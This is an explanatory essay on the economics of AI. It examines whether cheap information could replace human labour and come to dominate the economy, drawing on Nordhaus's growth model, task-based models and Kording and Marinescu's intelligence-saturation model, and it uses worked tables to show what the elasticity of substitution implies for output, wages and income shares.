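# Can information replace human labour? The empirical question behind whether superintelligence could dominate the economy

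## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He argues that cheaper computation does not necessarily mean the whole economy will eventually speed up, because an economy "does not run on bits alone". Consumers need food as well as information, and firms also need labour, energy and natural resources.

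Artificial intelligence (AI) could make design, diagnosis, legal drafting and research cheaper, not just arithmetic. If information of every sort became nearly free, would the owners of computers, software and AI systems receive almost all income, or would firms still need people and have to pay them? The answer depends on how easily information can replace everything else, which Nordhaus (2015), in an earlier version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called the key question. It remains central to newer models. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, treats how easily AI can replace formal-sector workers as its pivotal parameter.

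### What the words cover

*Information input* means the services of computation, software, data and AI systems that firms use in production. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, define AI similarly, as a form of capital composed of software, data and computing power. The program that steers a robot's arm is information input, but the steel in the arm is not. The boundary is less clear for computing hardware, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) counts as physical capital, along with robots and buildings. That paper separates out only the instructions, reasoning that every machine needs an operator, human or AI, so people and AI compete to supply the instructions while the machines do the physical work.

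*Human labour* is the work people do, with their hands or their heads. Nordhaus's main model has only two inputs, information capital and "labor", and "labor" includes everything that is not information capital, such as land and energy. If information fails to take over in such a model, the income goes to "labor" but not necessarily to people. In principle, the answer to both halves of the question could be no, with information and people both earning little and landowners earning nearly everything.

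The usual source for the term *superintelligence* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition leaves open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It covers only intellect, not manual ability, factories or what customers want.

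An input's *cost share* is the fraction of total cost, or of income, that goes to it. Information would *dominate the economy* if its cost share tended to one and its growth determined the growth of the whole economy. A share that stopped rising at 60%, or even 90%, would not count as dominance. A sector or task is *immune* if it continues to need human labour however cheap information becomes.

### The elasticity of substitution

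Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which John Hicks introduced in 1932. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms raise their use of information relative to labour by about 2% when σ is 2, but by only about 0.5% when σ is 0.5.

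What happens to spending follows directly. With σ at 2, firms use 2% more information per worker and pay 1% less for each unit, so their spending on information rises by about 1% relative to their wage bill. With σ at 0.5, the price cut outweighs the extra use, and relative spending on information falls by about half a per cent. At exactly one the two effects cancel. This is why one is the dividing line. Above it, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of cost, and economists call the two inputs *substitutes*. Below it, the cheaper input takes a shrinking share, and the inputs are *complements*. Bontadini and colleagues write the rule as an equation:

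ln(information's share ÷ labour's share) = constant + (σ − 1) · ln(wage ÷ price of information)

The sign of σ − 1 decides the direction.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, give two examples from consumer spending. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, so when it was much scarcer, its price was high enough to take a larger share of people's incomes. That share shrank as food became abundant. Factory goods and handmade goods substitute easily for each other, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as these became plentiful. At one extreme, left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, and people buy them in the same ratio whatever their prices. At the other extreme, the elasticity is infinite, and buyers take whichever good is cheaper.

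To get from prices to output one needs a *production function*, a formula for how much output the inputs yield. Most of this literature uses the *CES production function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is output, I is information input and L is human labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of information, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. σ is below one when ρ is negative and above one when ρ is positive. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = I^a · L^(1−a), for which σ is one.

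The table shows the results of raising information from 1 to 100 while holding labour at 1, with a = 0.5. Before the increase, output is 1 in every case, half of it goes to each input, and the wage is 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Output | Price of information relative to the wage | Information's cost share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 1/10,000 | about 1% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1/100 | 50% | 5 |
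| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | 1/10 | about 91% | 2.75 |

When σ = 0.5, output is 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1 ÷ 0.505. A hundredfold increase in information has not quite doubled output, and no further increase could take it past 2. The price column explains the shares. At σ = 0.5 there are a hundred units of information for each unit of labour, but each unit sells for a ten-thousandth of the wage, so information earns a hundredth of what labour earns. At σ = 2 the price has dropped only to a tenth of the wage, so information earns ten times what labour earns. If information rises to 10,000 in that case, its share reaches 99%.

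σ also determines what happens to output when all labour is removed. If σ is 0.5 or 1, output falls to zero, however much information there is. If σ is 2, output falls from 30.25 to 25. In that case labour is replaceable in a plain sense: it raises output, but production can continue without it.

These figures assume competition and a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The shares are calculated by assuming each input is paid its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it. Nordhaus notes that income shares match the quantities in the model only under competitive conditions. A company with a monopoly on the best AI system could collect a larger share than the table shows. Trammell and Korinek point out that the true elasticity may vary with the ratio of the inputs and may drift over time, so an elasticity measured near the starting ratio may not hold after a hundredfold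 change in that ratio.

It is also hard to infer σ from a single example. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates a σ of 1 with newsletters that AI writes and people check and edit. This is a useful illustration, but the same newsroom could have a σ of 0.5 or 2. Estimating σ would require observing how the mix of software and editors changes when their relative price changes.

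### Dominance, growth, wages and jobs

Explosive growth, a collapse in wages and the loss of all jobs can each occur without AI dominating the economy, although people often use "AI takes over the economy" to mean one of them.

Fast growth doesn't require a change in shares. In the middle row of the table, output rises tenfold while information's share stays at 50%. Trammell and Korinek describe a milder historical case, two centuries in which output per person in industrial countries grew at a roughly constant rate while the fraction of output that went to wages also stayed roughly constant. Dominance also doesn't guarantee fast growth, because it only ties the economy's growth rate to information's, which could be fast or slow. Nordhaus considers an economy in which consumers readily switch their spending from handicrafts to information goods. Information comes to dominate consumption,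 and total consumption eventually grows at the information sector's rate, but that rate does not rise without limit. Two years earlier, he had counted such a shift in consumer spending as a "Singularity", but in the revision he reserved unbounded growth for substitution in production.

The confusion does most harm when discussing wages, partly because economists use "complement" in two senses. In the sense above, information and labour are complements if σ is below one. In another common sense, they are complements whenever more of one raises the marginal product of the other, which is true at every finite σ in the two-input CES formula. So when σ is above one, cheap information can reduce labour's share while still raising wages. In the bottom row of the table, for example, labour's share falls from 50% to 9% while the wage rises from 0.5 to 2.75. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* says that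 whether σ is above or below one settles whether automation displaces or complements workers. This is a common description, but a reader could easily take it to mean that wages fall as soon as σ passes one.

Trammell and Korinek show that in a two-input model, wages stagnate but do not fall even if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Wages can fall only if a third input, such as land, becomes scarce relative to people and machines combined. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes physical capital as a third input. In its model, an expansion of AI lowers labour's share of income if and only if σ is above one, and lowers the wage only if σ is above about 3.03. The second threshold is one divided by a parameter calibrated at about 0.33, so it would change with the calibration. The finding that the two thresholds differ is more durable. For any σ between them, workers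 earn more in absolute terms but receive a smaller share of total income.

Most of these models rule out mass unemployment by assumption. Trammell and Korinek say in a footnote that they assume markets clear and every worker has a job. They think this is harmless for a world like that of the past century, but less so if wages fall a great deal. To produce unemployment, a model needs something that stops pay from falling. Nordhaus adds this in a variant where information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. If income support sets the lowest wage that unskilled workers will accept, their unemployment rate goes to 100%. Skilled workers all keep their jobs and their pay rises rapidly, but their share of national income tends to zero.

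### Substitution within a task and across tasks

A single σ for the whole economy mixes two different kinds of adjustment. *Substitution within a task* means that a machine replaces a person in doing the same thing. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft cockpit, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and going from one to none, as with a drone, makes the ratio infinite. He also cites the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people with a rare gift for adding columns of figures quickly. Mechanical calculators arrived around 1900 and replaced them.

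*Substitution across tasks* means using more of one task's output to make up for less of another's. For example, a director might budget 50 for dancers and 50 for visual effects software in a musical film. If the software becomes a hundred times cheaper and she keeps the same mixture of dancing and effects, the film costs 50.5, and the dancers receive 99% of it. If she instead cuts half the dance numbers and fills the time with effects, she is substituting across tasks, and the dancers' share drops. How far she can go depends on how willing the audience is to accept effects in place of dancing, which improvements in the software do not directly change.

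Now suppose the software learns to generate the dancing too, at a hundredth of the dancers' price, and audiences do not mind. This is substitution within a task. The film costs 1 and the dancers get nothing, though the mixture of dancing and effects has not changed. So poor substitution across tasks protects workers only as long as some task still requires them. When one does, it protects them very well, because spending concentrates on the task that machines cannot do. Economists call such a task a *bottleneck*, or weak link, because it limits output however abundant the rest becomes.

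The economy-wide elasticity, σ, reflects both kinds of substitution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* expects the relation between people and AI to change in stages. People first use AI as a tool, then AI performs some tasks alone but not others, and finally it can perform every essential task alone. The paper represents the earlier stages by an elasticity below one between human and AI cognitive work, and the last stage by an elasticity above one. On this account, σ summarises which tasks machines can do at a given time, so a breakthrough in one hard-to-automate task could change it. Bontadini and colleagues warn that even a well-measured σ does not determine how much total output rises, because that depends on whether firms use AI for the tasks that were holding production back.

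## Nordhaus's growth model: what follows from each elasticity

Nordhaus circulated his model in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He built it on an argument that Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). Simon believed that computers would "be able to do anything a man can do", but he still expected nearly all the gains from automation to go to workers.

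### Simon's argument that workers gain

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on an economics blog, works through Simon's reasoning. His economy makes one good, which people can either consume or use as capital. One unit of the good takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. With the price of the good set at 1, a wage of *w* and an interest rate of *r*, competition makes cost equal price:

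w·a + (1 + r)·b = 1

An invention is worth adopting if it brings the left-hand side below 1 at the old wage and interest rate. Producers then expand and compete for labour and capital until the cost is back at 1, so either *w* or *r* must rise. Simon argued that *r* would barely move, because people save more when capital pays more than they require. The number of workers doesn't respond like this, so the gain goes into wages, even if the invention only saves labour. Wages could fall only if the new technique needed so much extra capital that interest rates rose sharply. In a comment under the post, the economist Ben Moll mentions a project with two colleagues that overturns the result by making the supply of capital less responsive.

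Simon also took capital's share of national income to be nearly constant, which Nordhaus calls a mistake. Labour's share can fall even when wages rise, as a small example shows. Suppose the wage is 1 and the interest rate is 10%, so that each unit of capital used costs 1.10 with interest. A unit of output takes 0.56 hours of labour and 0.4 units of capital, so it costs 1 and labour receives 56% of income. A new technique needs only 0.14 hours but 0.6 units of capital. At the old prices it costs 0.80, so firms adopt it, and the wage rises to about 2.43, where the cost is 1 again. Pay has more than doubled, as Simon said it would, but labour's share has dropped to 34% because output per hour has quadrupled.

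Nordhaus also doubts Simon's view that productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon defended forecasts of average income of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, a doubling every twenty years, or growth of about 3.5% a year. Nordhaus thinks that if computers could do anything people can do, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal. He uses his own model, in which capital's share can change, to work out when the acceleration would happen.

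### When consumers do the substituting

Nordhaus starts with what people buy. There are two goods, which he calls information and handicrafts, and producers make both from the same input. Productivity rises at a rate h₁ in information and at a slower rate h₂ in handicrafts. The rule for how spending moves takes three steps:

1. Under competition, prices follow costs, so the price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h₁ − h₂.
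2. By the definition of σ, which here describes consumers' choices between the two goods, the quantity of information bought relative to handicrafts rises at σ(h₁ − h₂).
3. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), which is (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

Nordhaus uses computers as an example. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year relative to other things people bought, and they made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000. If σ is 1.25, spending on computers relative to spending on everything else rises by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% a year, which takes their share to about 2.6% after a decade. Nordhaus says this almost exactly matches what happened. The match is weak evidence for a σ of 1.25, because it covers one product over one decade, and the share could also have risen because computers had acquired new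 uses. The rule omits such changes, and it assumes that people who become richer at unchanged prices keep buying the two goods in the same proportions.

At that pace, information's share of spending would take about 156 years to rise from 2% to 50%, and roughly another 90 years to reach 90%, so the effect on growth is small at first. Total consumption grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by the two shares. In Nordhaus's example, the rise in the computer share adds about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth over the decade.

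If σ is below one, spending moves towards the sector that is improving more slowly. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s, drawing partly on a study of the performing arts with William Bowen. A live concert takes as many musicians as it did a century ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as *Baumol's cost disease*. If people keep buying concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the sector that is not improving, which slows the growth of the whole economy. Nordhaus calls the reverse case, in which spending moves towards the fast-improving sector, Baumol's "cost euphoria".

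Suppose information and handicrafts each start with half of all spending, and productivity grows by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts. Total consumption grows by 5.5% a year at first. If σ is 0.5, information's share of spending falls to about 10% in fifty years and growth slows to about 1.9%. If σ is 1.5, its share rises to about 90% and growth reaches about 9.1%. Growth in the second case can approach 10% but never exceed it, because productivity grows no faster than that in either sector.

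### When firms do the substituting

In production there is no such limit. Nordhaus goes back to a single good that people can consume or invest, as in Simon's model. Firms make it from labour, which grows at a rate *n*, and information capital, K. Each unit of information capital also becomes more effective every year, at a constant rate *h*. People save a fixed fraction *s* of output, Y, and invest it in more information capital. Leaving aside wear and tear, output grows at the rate

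g = α·(h + s·Y/K) + (1 − α)·n

where α is information's share of income. The term *h* is the improvement in the capital that firms already have, and s·Y/K is the growth in its quantity. As information becomes more plentiful relative to labour, σ determines what happens to α.

With σ below one, α tends to zero, so the first term of the equation disappears. Output then grows only as fast as the labour force, and output per head stops growing. Nordhaus says that improvements in information technology will "eventually be irrelevant to the economy" if σ is below one for both firms and consumers. This applies only to further improvements, because production would stop without the information already in use. Output per worker may also rise a lot before growth stops. For a CES production function, the ceiling on output per worker, as a multiple of its starting level, is labour's starting share raised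 to the power −σ/(1 − σ). The table gives this ceiling for two starting points.

| σ | Information starts with 10% of income | Information starts with 50% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.52 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.58 times | 512 times |

If σ is 0.9, output per worker could grow by a factor of five hundred before stagnating in an economy that already pays half its income to information, but only by a factor of about two and a half in one that pays a tenth. Finding that σ is below one would therefore rule out dominance but leave open how much growth was still to come.

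When σ is exactly one, α is constant, and output and information capital eventually grow at the same rate. Setting the two rates equal in the equation gives growth per head of αh/(1 − α). If information improves by 10% a year, output per head grows indefinitely by about 1.1% a year when information's share of income is a tenth, and by 10% a year when its share is half.

When σ is above one, α tends to one and the labour term drops out, leaving g = h + s·Y/K. Output becomes nearly proportional to information capital multiplied by its effectiveness, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, rises at the rate *h*. The term s·Y/K rises at the same rate, doubling about every seven years if *h* is 10%. The growth rate therefore increases without limit, although it is finite at every date.

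This happens because the economy produces information capital. More information capital raises output, and people invest part of that output in making still more. Trammell and Korinek show that, with σ above one, this loop is enough for steady exponential growth even if technology never improves. If technology does improve, each round is more productive than the last. The loop also exists when σ is below one, but each extra unit of information then adds less than the one before because there are too few people to work with it.

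Nordhaus ran a simulation to check whether this would take millennia to matter. He kept the number of workers constant, set σ at 1.25 and let information capital improve by 10% a year. For decades the economy looks fairly ordinary. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. If effective capital grows more slowly, the economy follows the same path but takes off much later.

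Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on Nordhaus's paper, points out that growth accelerates in his model even though the rate of innovation never changes. This differs from the more familiar story, in which AI speeds up invention by doing research. Some older growth models also produce runaway growth, but by assuming increasing returns to research, whereas Nordhaus's produces it only by replacing labour with something that firms can manufacture. If AI also made *h* rise, the take-off would come sooner.

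### Why wages can soar while labour's share vanishes

By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, while labour's share of income is heading for zero. With a CES production function and a fixed number of workers, wages grow at 1/σ times the rate of output, or four-fifths as fast when σ is 1.25. When output is growing by 20% a year, wages grow by about 16%, which is extraordinary by historical standards, but labour's share falls by about 4% of its value each year. By the time output has risen a thousandfold, wages have risen about 250-fold, and a labour share that began at 60% has fallen to about 15%.

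Wages rise because information is an imperfect substitute for labour, so more information makes an hour of human work more productive. But as wages rise, firms can use information instead of labour, which keeps wages from rising as fast as output. Trammell and Korinek list, as one possible end point of advanced AI, wages that are very high in absolute terms but close to zero per cent of output.

Nordhaus calls this outcome the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting John Maynard Keynes's phrase about people who live off their capital. People still receive capital income as long as they own the companies, directly or through their governments, so average income grows as fast as output per person. How evenly that income is spread depends on taxes, benefits and inheritance, which the model omits.

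Nordhaus also writes that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but this seems to conflict with his own equations. The return on a unit of information capital before depreciation is α·Y/K, and both α and Y/K rise as growth accelerates. The return falls to zero when σ is below one, the case he says Keynes had in mind.

### What the model leaves out

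In Nordhaus's model only information capital accumulates, and his broad category of labour includes ordinary buildings and machine tools. When σ is below one, the ceiling on output per head is therefore partly a result of how he groups the inputs, since a real economy could raise it by adding buildings and machines. The wage that grows by 200% a year in the simulation is also the payment to this whole broad category, and the model cannot show how much of it workers would receive.

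It also treats all labour as alike. Nordhaus considers one variant in which information replaces only unskilled workers and another in which it replaces only skilled workers. In the second, computers diagnose patients, teach classes and set interest rates, while people plug in the machines and attach the monitors. As the skilled jobs disappear, everyone ends up doing unskilled work. Labour's share still tends to zero if σ is above one for that remaining work, but pay is much more equal among workers than in the first variant. The average elasticity could be the same in both variants, so it can't be used to tell which workers would lose.

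The model's most consequential simplification is that σ never changes. With a σ of 1.25, raising information's share from 40% to 80% takes a 7,776-fold increase in effective information per worker, and σ has to stay at 1.25 throughout. If firms reached a point where the remaining human work was hard to replace and σ fell below one, growth would slow again, however fast it had become. Trammell and Korinek interpret Nordhaus's scenario as the opposite change, in which AI lifts σ above one. They note that nothing in his equations refers explicitly to AI, which enters only as a change in the parameters made "behind the scenes". The model therefore doesn't explain how AI would raise σ.

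## Models of tasks and sectors: how work left to people limits the rest

*Task models* offer an account of what could change σ. They divide production into separate tasks, such as tilling a field, reading a scan or closing a sale. How easily machines replace people in the whole economy then depends on which tasks machines can do. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach twenty years later. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a paper still marked preliminary, uses a recent version.

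### How a task model works

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within each task, and a firm uses whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a clerk costs 30 an hour and processes 10 forms an hour, which is 3 per form. A machine that costs 160 an hour and processes 40 forms an hour costs 4 per form, so the firm uses the clerk. If the machine's hourly cost falls below 120, or its speed rises above about 53 forms an hour, the firm gives it every form.

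A CES function with σ below one then combines the tasks, which makes each one a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when one rubber seal failed. In office work, the weak link may be a decision. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, as Jones notes, but a person still has to choose which matrix.

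The model has a fixed list of tasks, and only the way people or machines do them changes. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. A fixed list keeps the mathematics simple, but it excludes cases in which a firm loosens the bottleneck by redesigning production to eliminate an awkward task.

Splitting production into tasks gives two elasticities where Nordhaus has one. The first, σ, measures substitution across tasks. The second measures substitution between machines and people in the economy as a whole, and it is larger because firms also hand more tasks to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Machines' share of income falls when they get better at tasks they already do, since σ is below one, and rises when they take over more tasks. These effects can offset each other, so the share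 can stay flat for decades during rapid automation. A low σ across tasks rules out dominance by machines only while people still do some of the tasks.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives σ, the elasticity between labour and AI, from costs. A firm has to train or adapt an AI model before the model can do a task, and the firm pays that cost whether it needs the task done ten times or ten million times. AI therefore has its greatest advantage over people in tasks that firms do on a large scale, so σ depends on the size of the job as well as on what AI can do.

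### The ceiling on output

Suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while the output of all the other tasks stayed the same. If σ is below one, total output has a ceiling like the one in Nordhaus's model, and it takes three steps to derive:

1. Raise output to the power (σ − 1)/σ, and the CES function becomes a simple sum with one term for each task. Under competition, each task's part of the sum equals its share of total cost. If the tasks about to become unlimited have a cost share of s, they make up s of the sum and the other tasks make up 1 − s.
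2. The power is negative, so a task's term gets smaller as the task becomes more plentiful. For an unlimited task it shrinks to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum.
3. Convert the sum back into output by raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1). Output has risen by the factor (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

In Nordhaus's model, s is information's share of income, but here it can be the share of any group of tasks, from a single occupation to nearly the whole economy. The table shows how high output could rise, as a multiple of its starting level.

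| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 38 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 16 | 512 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 | 512 billion |

An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years but takes about 315 years to grow 512-fold, so it matters how far σ is from one, as well as whether it is above or below one. Estimates need to be most precise when σ is close to one, where an error of 0.1 can change the ceiling from 16 to 512.

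Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. In a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones said as a general rule that the gain equals the sector's share of output. But for small shares the gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ), which equals the share only when σ is 0.5. For software, the gain is under 1% at the σ of 0.3 that he and Tonetti prefer, and about 6% at 0.75. They also consider unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. That would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they give 18%).

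The software figure covers only an unlimited supply of what software already does. If AI-written programs took over work that accountants or dispatchers do now, s would be larger than 2%, and most predictions of a large effect from AI assume that programs will take over such work.

The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, although people who lose one kind of work can move to another. Suppose labour is the only input and everyone is equally good at every task. If machines take over half the work, the displaced workers move to the other half and double its output, so at σ = 0.5 total output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Jones and Tonetti's equation for a uniform workforce includes this extra gain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a lawyer who retrains as an electrician may not be very good at the job, and electricians also need vans and tools.

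### When only a few tasks remain

The last row of the table describes an economy in which people still do 5% of the work. At σ = 0.3, machines with unlimited capacity for everything else would less than quadruple output. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the work they still do, as in Baumol's cost disease. Automating the last 5% can matter more than all the automation before it, because machines could then produce more machines without any help from people, and this limit would disappear.

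Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some work, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor disputes this in a blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic growth, and argues that σ "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link. That date depends on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests extending to physical work, which is the point in dispute.

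The claim about σ holds for wages, because a bottleneck doesn't raise the wages of workers outside it. The claim holds less well for output. The blogger expects energy to be one of the limits after 2030. If so, energy replaces human work in the ceiling formula, and σ still determines how tightly energy limits output.

### An intelligence sector and a physical sector

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy according to what AI can make abundant. They wanted a single model in which AI researchers who expect explosive growth and economists who don't could identify the number they disagree about.

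Their *intelligence sector* contains everything people can do virtually, such as writing, analysis and programming. The *physical sector* contains work that needs a body or someone's presence. Surgery, arguing a case in court and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. A CES function combines the two:

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·Q^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is the output of the physical sector, Q is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ (tau) sets the weight of the physical sector. Physical output comes from workers and ordinary capital. Intelligence output comes from workers and AI capital. AI capital means effective computing power, so a better algorithm counts the same way as more chips. AI performs some fraction of the intelligence tasks and people perform the rest. Workers move between the sectors until both pay the same wage.

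When the sectors are complements, ρ is negative, and Q^ρ shrinks towards zero as intelligence output grows. Total output then approaches τ^(1/ρ)·P, a fixed multiple of physical output, and further intelligence adds almost nothing, an effect called intelligence saturation. Faster progress in AI brings the economy to this limit sooner but doesn't raise that limit. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* explains the idea with a baseball batter. A better brain would predict the ball's path more accurately, but even a perfect prediction is useless if the arm can't move fast enough.

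Kording and Marinescu cite several cases of diminishing returns to intelligence as evidence for their model. Cognitive ability dips slightly among the top 3% of earners. Research productivity has fallen as the number of researchers has grown, and information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak. But diminishing returns don't imply saturation. In a CES function, an input that grows alone has diminishing returns at every finite σ, including values above one, where output has no ceiling. The evidence therefore fits their model, but it would also fit one in which output never saturates.

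The model's central number, the elasticity between intelligence and physical output, is also uncertain because no one has measured it directly. The paper uses 0.6, from the middle of the range that an earlier study found for capital and labour in US manufacturing, on the reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. But factory workers mostly do manual jobs, which belong to the physical sector under the paper's own definition. The figure therefore reflects how easily machines replace manual labour more than how easily intelligence replaces physical work. Kording says that economists could and should measure the right elasticity.

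### Why wages rise and then fall

In the baseline simulation, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks while the amounts of AI and physical capital stay fixed. Automation raises output, which pushes wages up by making physical work more valuable, because the two sectors are complements. But it also pushes wages down by moving people from intelligence work into the physical sector, where more of them share the same machines and buildings.

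The baseline uses 0.6 both between the sectors and between capital and labour within the physical sector. The wage is then proportional to (Y ÷ β)^(1/0.6), where β is the fraction of workers in the physical sector. Pay rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than β does. Solving the equations with the paper's baseline values gives these results, with output and the wage starting at 1:

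| Intelligence tasks done by AI | Output | Workers in the physical sector | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 18% | 1 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 60% | 1.34 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 71% | 1.31 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 100% | 1.07 |

Over the first 30% of automation, output nearly quadruples while the physical workforce grows 3.3-fold, so wages rise. From there to full automation, output grows by less than 50% while the physical workforce grows by two-thirds, and wages fall about a fifth from their peak. The paper's guess, based on the decline of routine office jobs, is that computers had already taken over about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. That would put today's economy in the stage where wages are still rising, and workers would see no warning of the later fall.

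Kording and Marinescu say they set the weight of capital within the physical sector, and the weight of the physical sector in total output, to illustrate a wage path with a hump. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages keep rising until full automation. Wages at full automation are far below their starting level if the elasticity between the sectors is 0.9, but above it if the elasticity is 0.5. Kording says the hump is a possibility, not a prediction.

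One result depends less on these choices. As long as substituting between physical and intelligence output is harder than substituting between intelligence tasks, automation can reduce wages only if it also reduces the share of workers in the intelligence sector. Statistical agencies could track that share. A decline wouldn't prove that wages were about to fall, though, because the share also declines in the first part of the table.

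### When AI capital keeps growing

Fixed AI capital is an odd assumption for a paper that stresses how fast AI grows. The paper defends it as a description of the short run, then drops it in a second set of simulations, where AI takes over all the intelligence tasks in five years while the stock of AI capital keeps doubling.

If AI capital doubles every 6 months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Wages rise throughout and level off some time after people have left the intelligence sector. If AI capital doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold in five years, and wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. Growth in AI raises physical workers' productivity fast enough to outweigh the crowding, so the hump in the baseline depends on AI spreading to new tasks without becoming more plentiful.

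Wages do fall in a third simulation, which keeps the 24-month doubling but raises the elasticity between the sectors to 1.33. They fall because customers readily accept virtual products in place of physical ones just as displaced workers are moving into the physical sector. Wages recover after full automation and can then grow without limit, because there is no saturation when σ is above one. Easy substitution therefore hurts workers during the transition but is better for them in the long run.

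By the time AI does all the intelligence work in the baseline, the intelligence sector receives about 54% of income. With σ at 0.6, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited AI could multiply output by at most a further 3.2 and wages by at most a further 6.9. Information's share of income would meanwhile fall towards zero. About 35% of income would go to workers and 65% to the owners of machines and buildings, so neither AI nor labour would dominate this economy. With σ at 0.9 and the same starting share, output could grow more than a thousandfold before levelling off.

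All of this assumes a fixed stock of physical capital. Firms would add to it, because crowding raises the return on equipment. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. Saturation would therefore mean that growth slowed to the pace at which people can build physical things. When Kording and Marinescu double the physical capital in their baseline, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak.

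### Robots and the line between the sectors

Physical work protects wages in this model because machines can't profitably replace the people who do it. As evidence, the paper cites robot prices, which it says fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, with the decline now slowing. The $20,000 figure comes from a 2021 article by the investment firm ARK, whose title says costs "could fall" by 2025, so the figure appears to be a forecast.

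Price may also be the wrong thing to look at. In a comment under Kording's post, a reader objects that robots mainly lack intelligence, in which case better AI would open up physical tasks almost as quickly as office work. Bayesian Investor reaches a similar conclusion but argues that robot software is already nearly good enough and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. The difference matters for the model because cheap information can turn physical tasks into information tasks if robots lack skill. But if they lack good hands, motors and batteries, someone has to design and manufacture these, and more computing helps mainly by speeding up the design.

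Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects robots to proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. He calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. People would no longer limit growth in such an economy, but information would not necessarily dominate it. Output could grow only as fast as factories produced more factories and robots. If information and physical capital remained complements, most income would go to the owners of the machines, energy and land.

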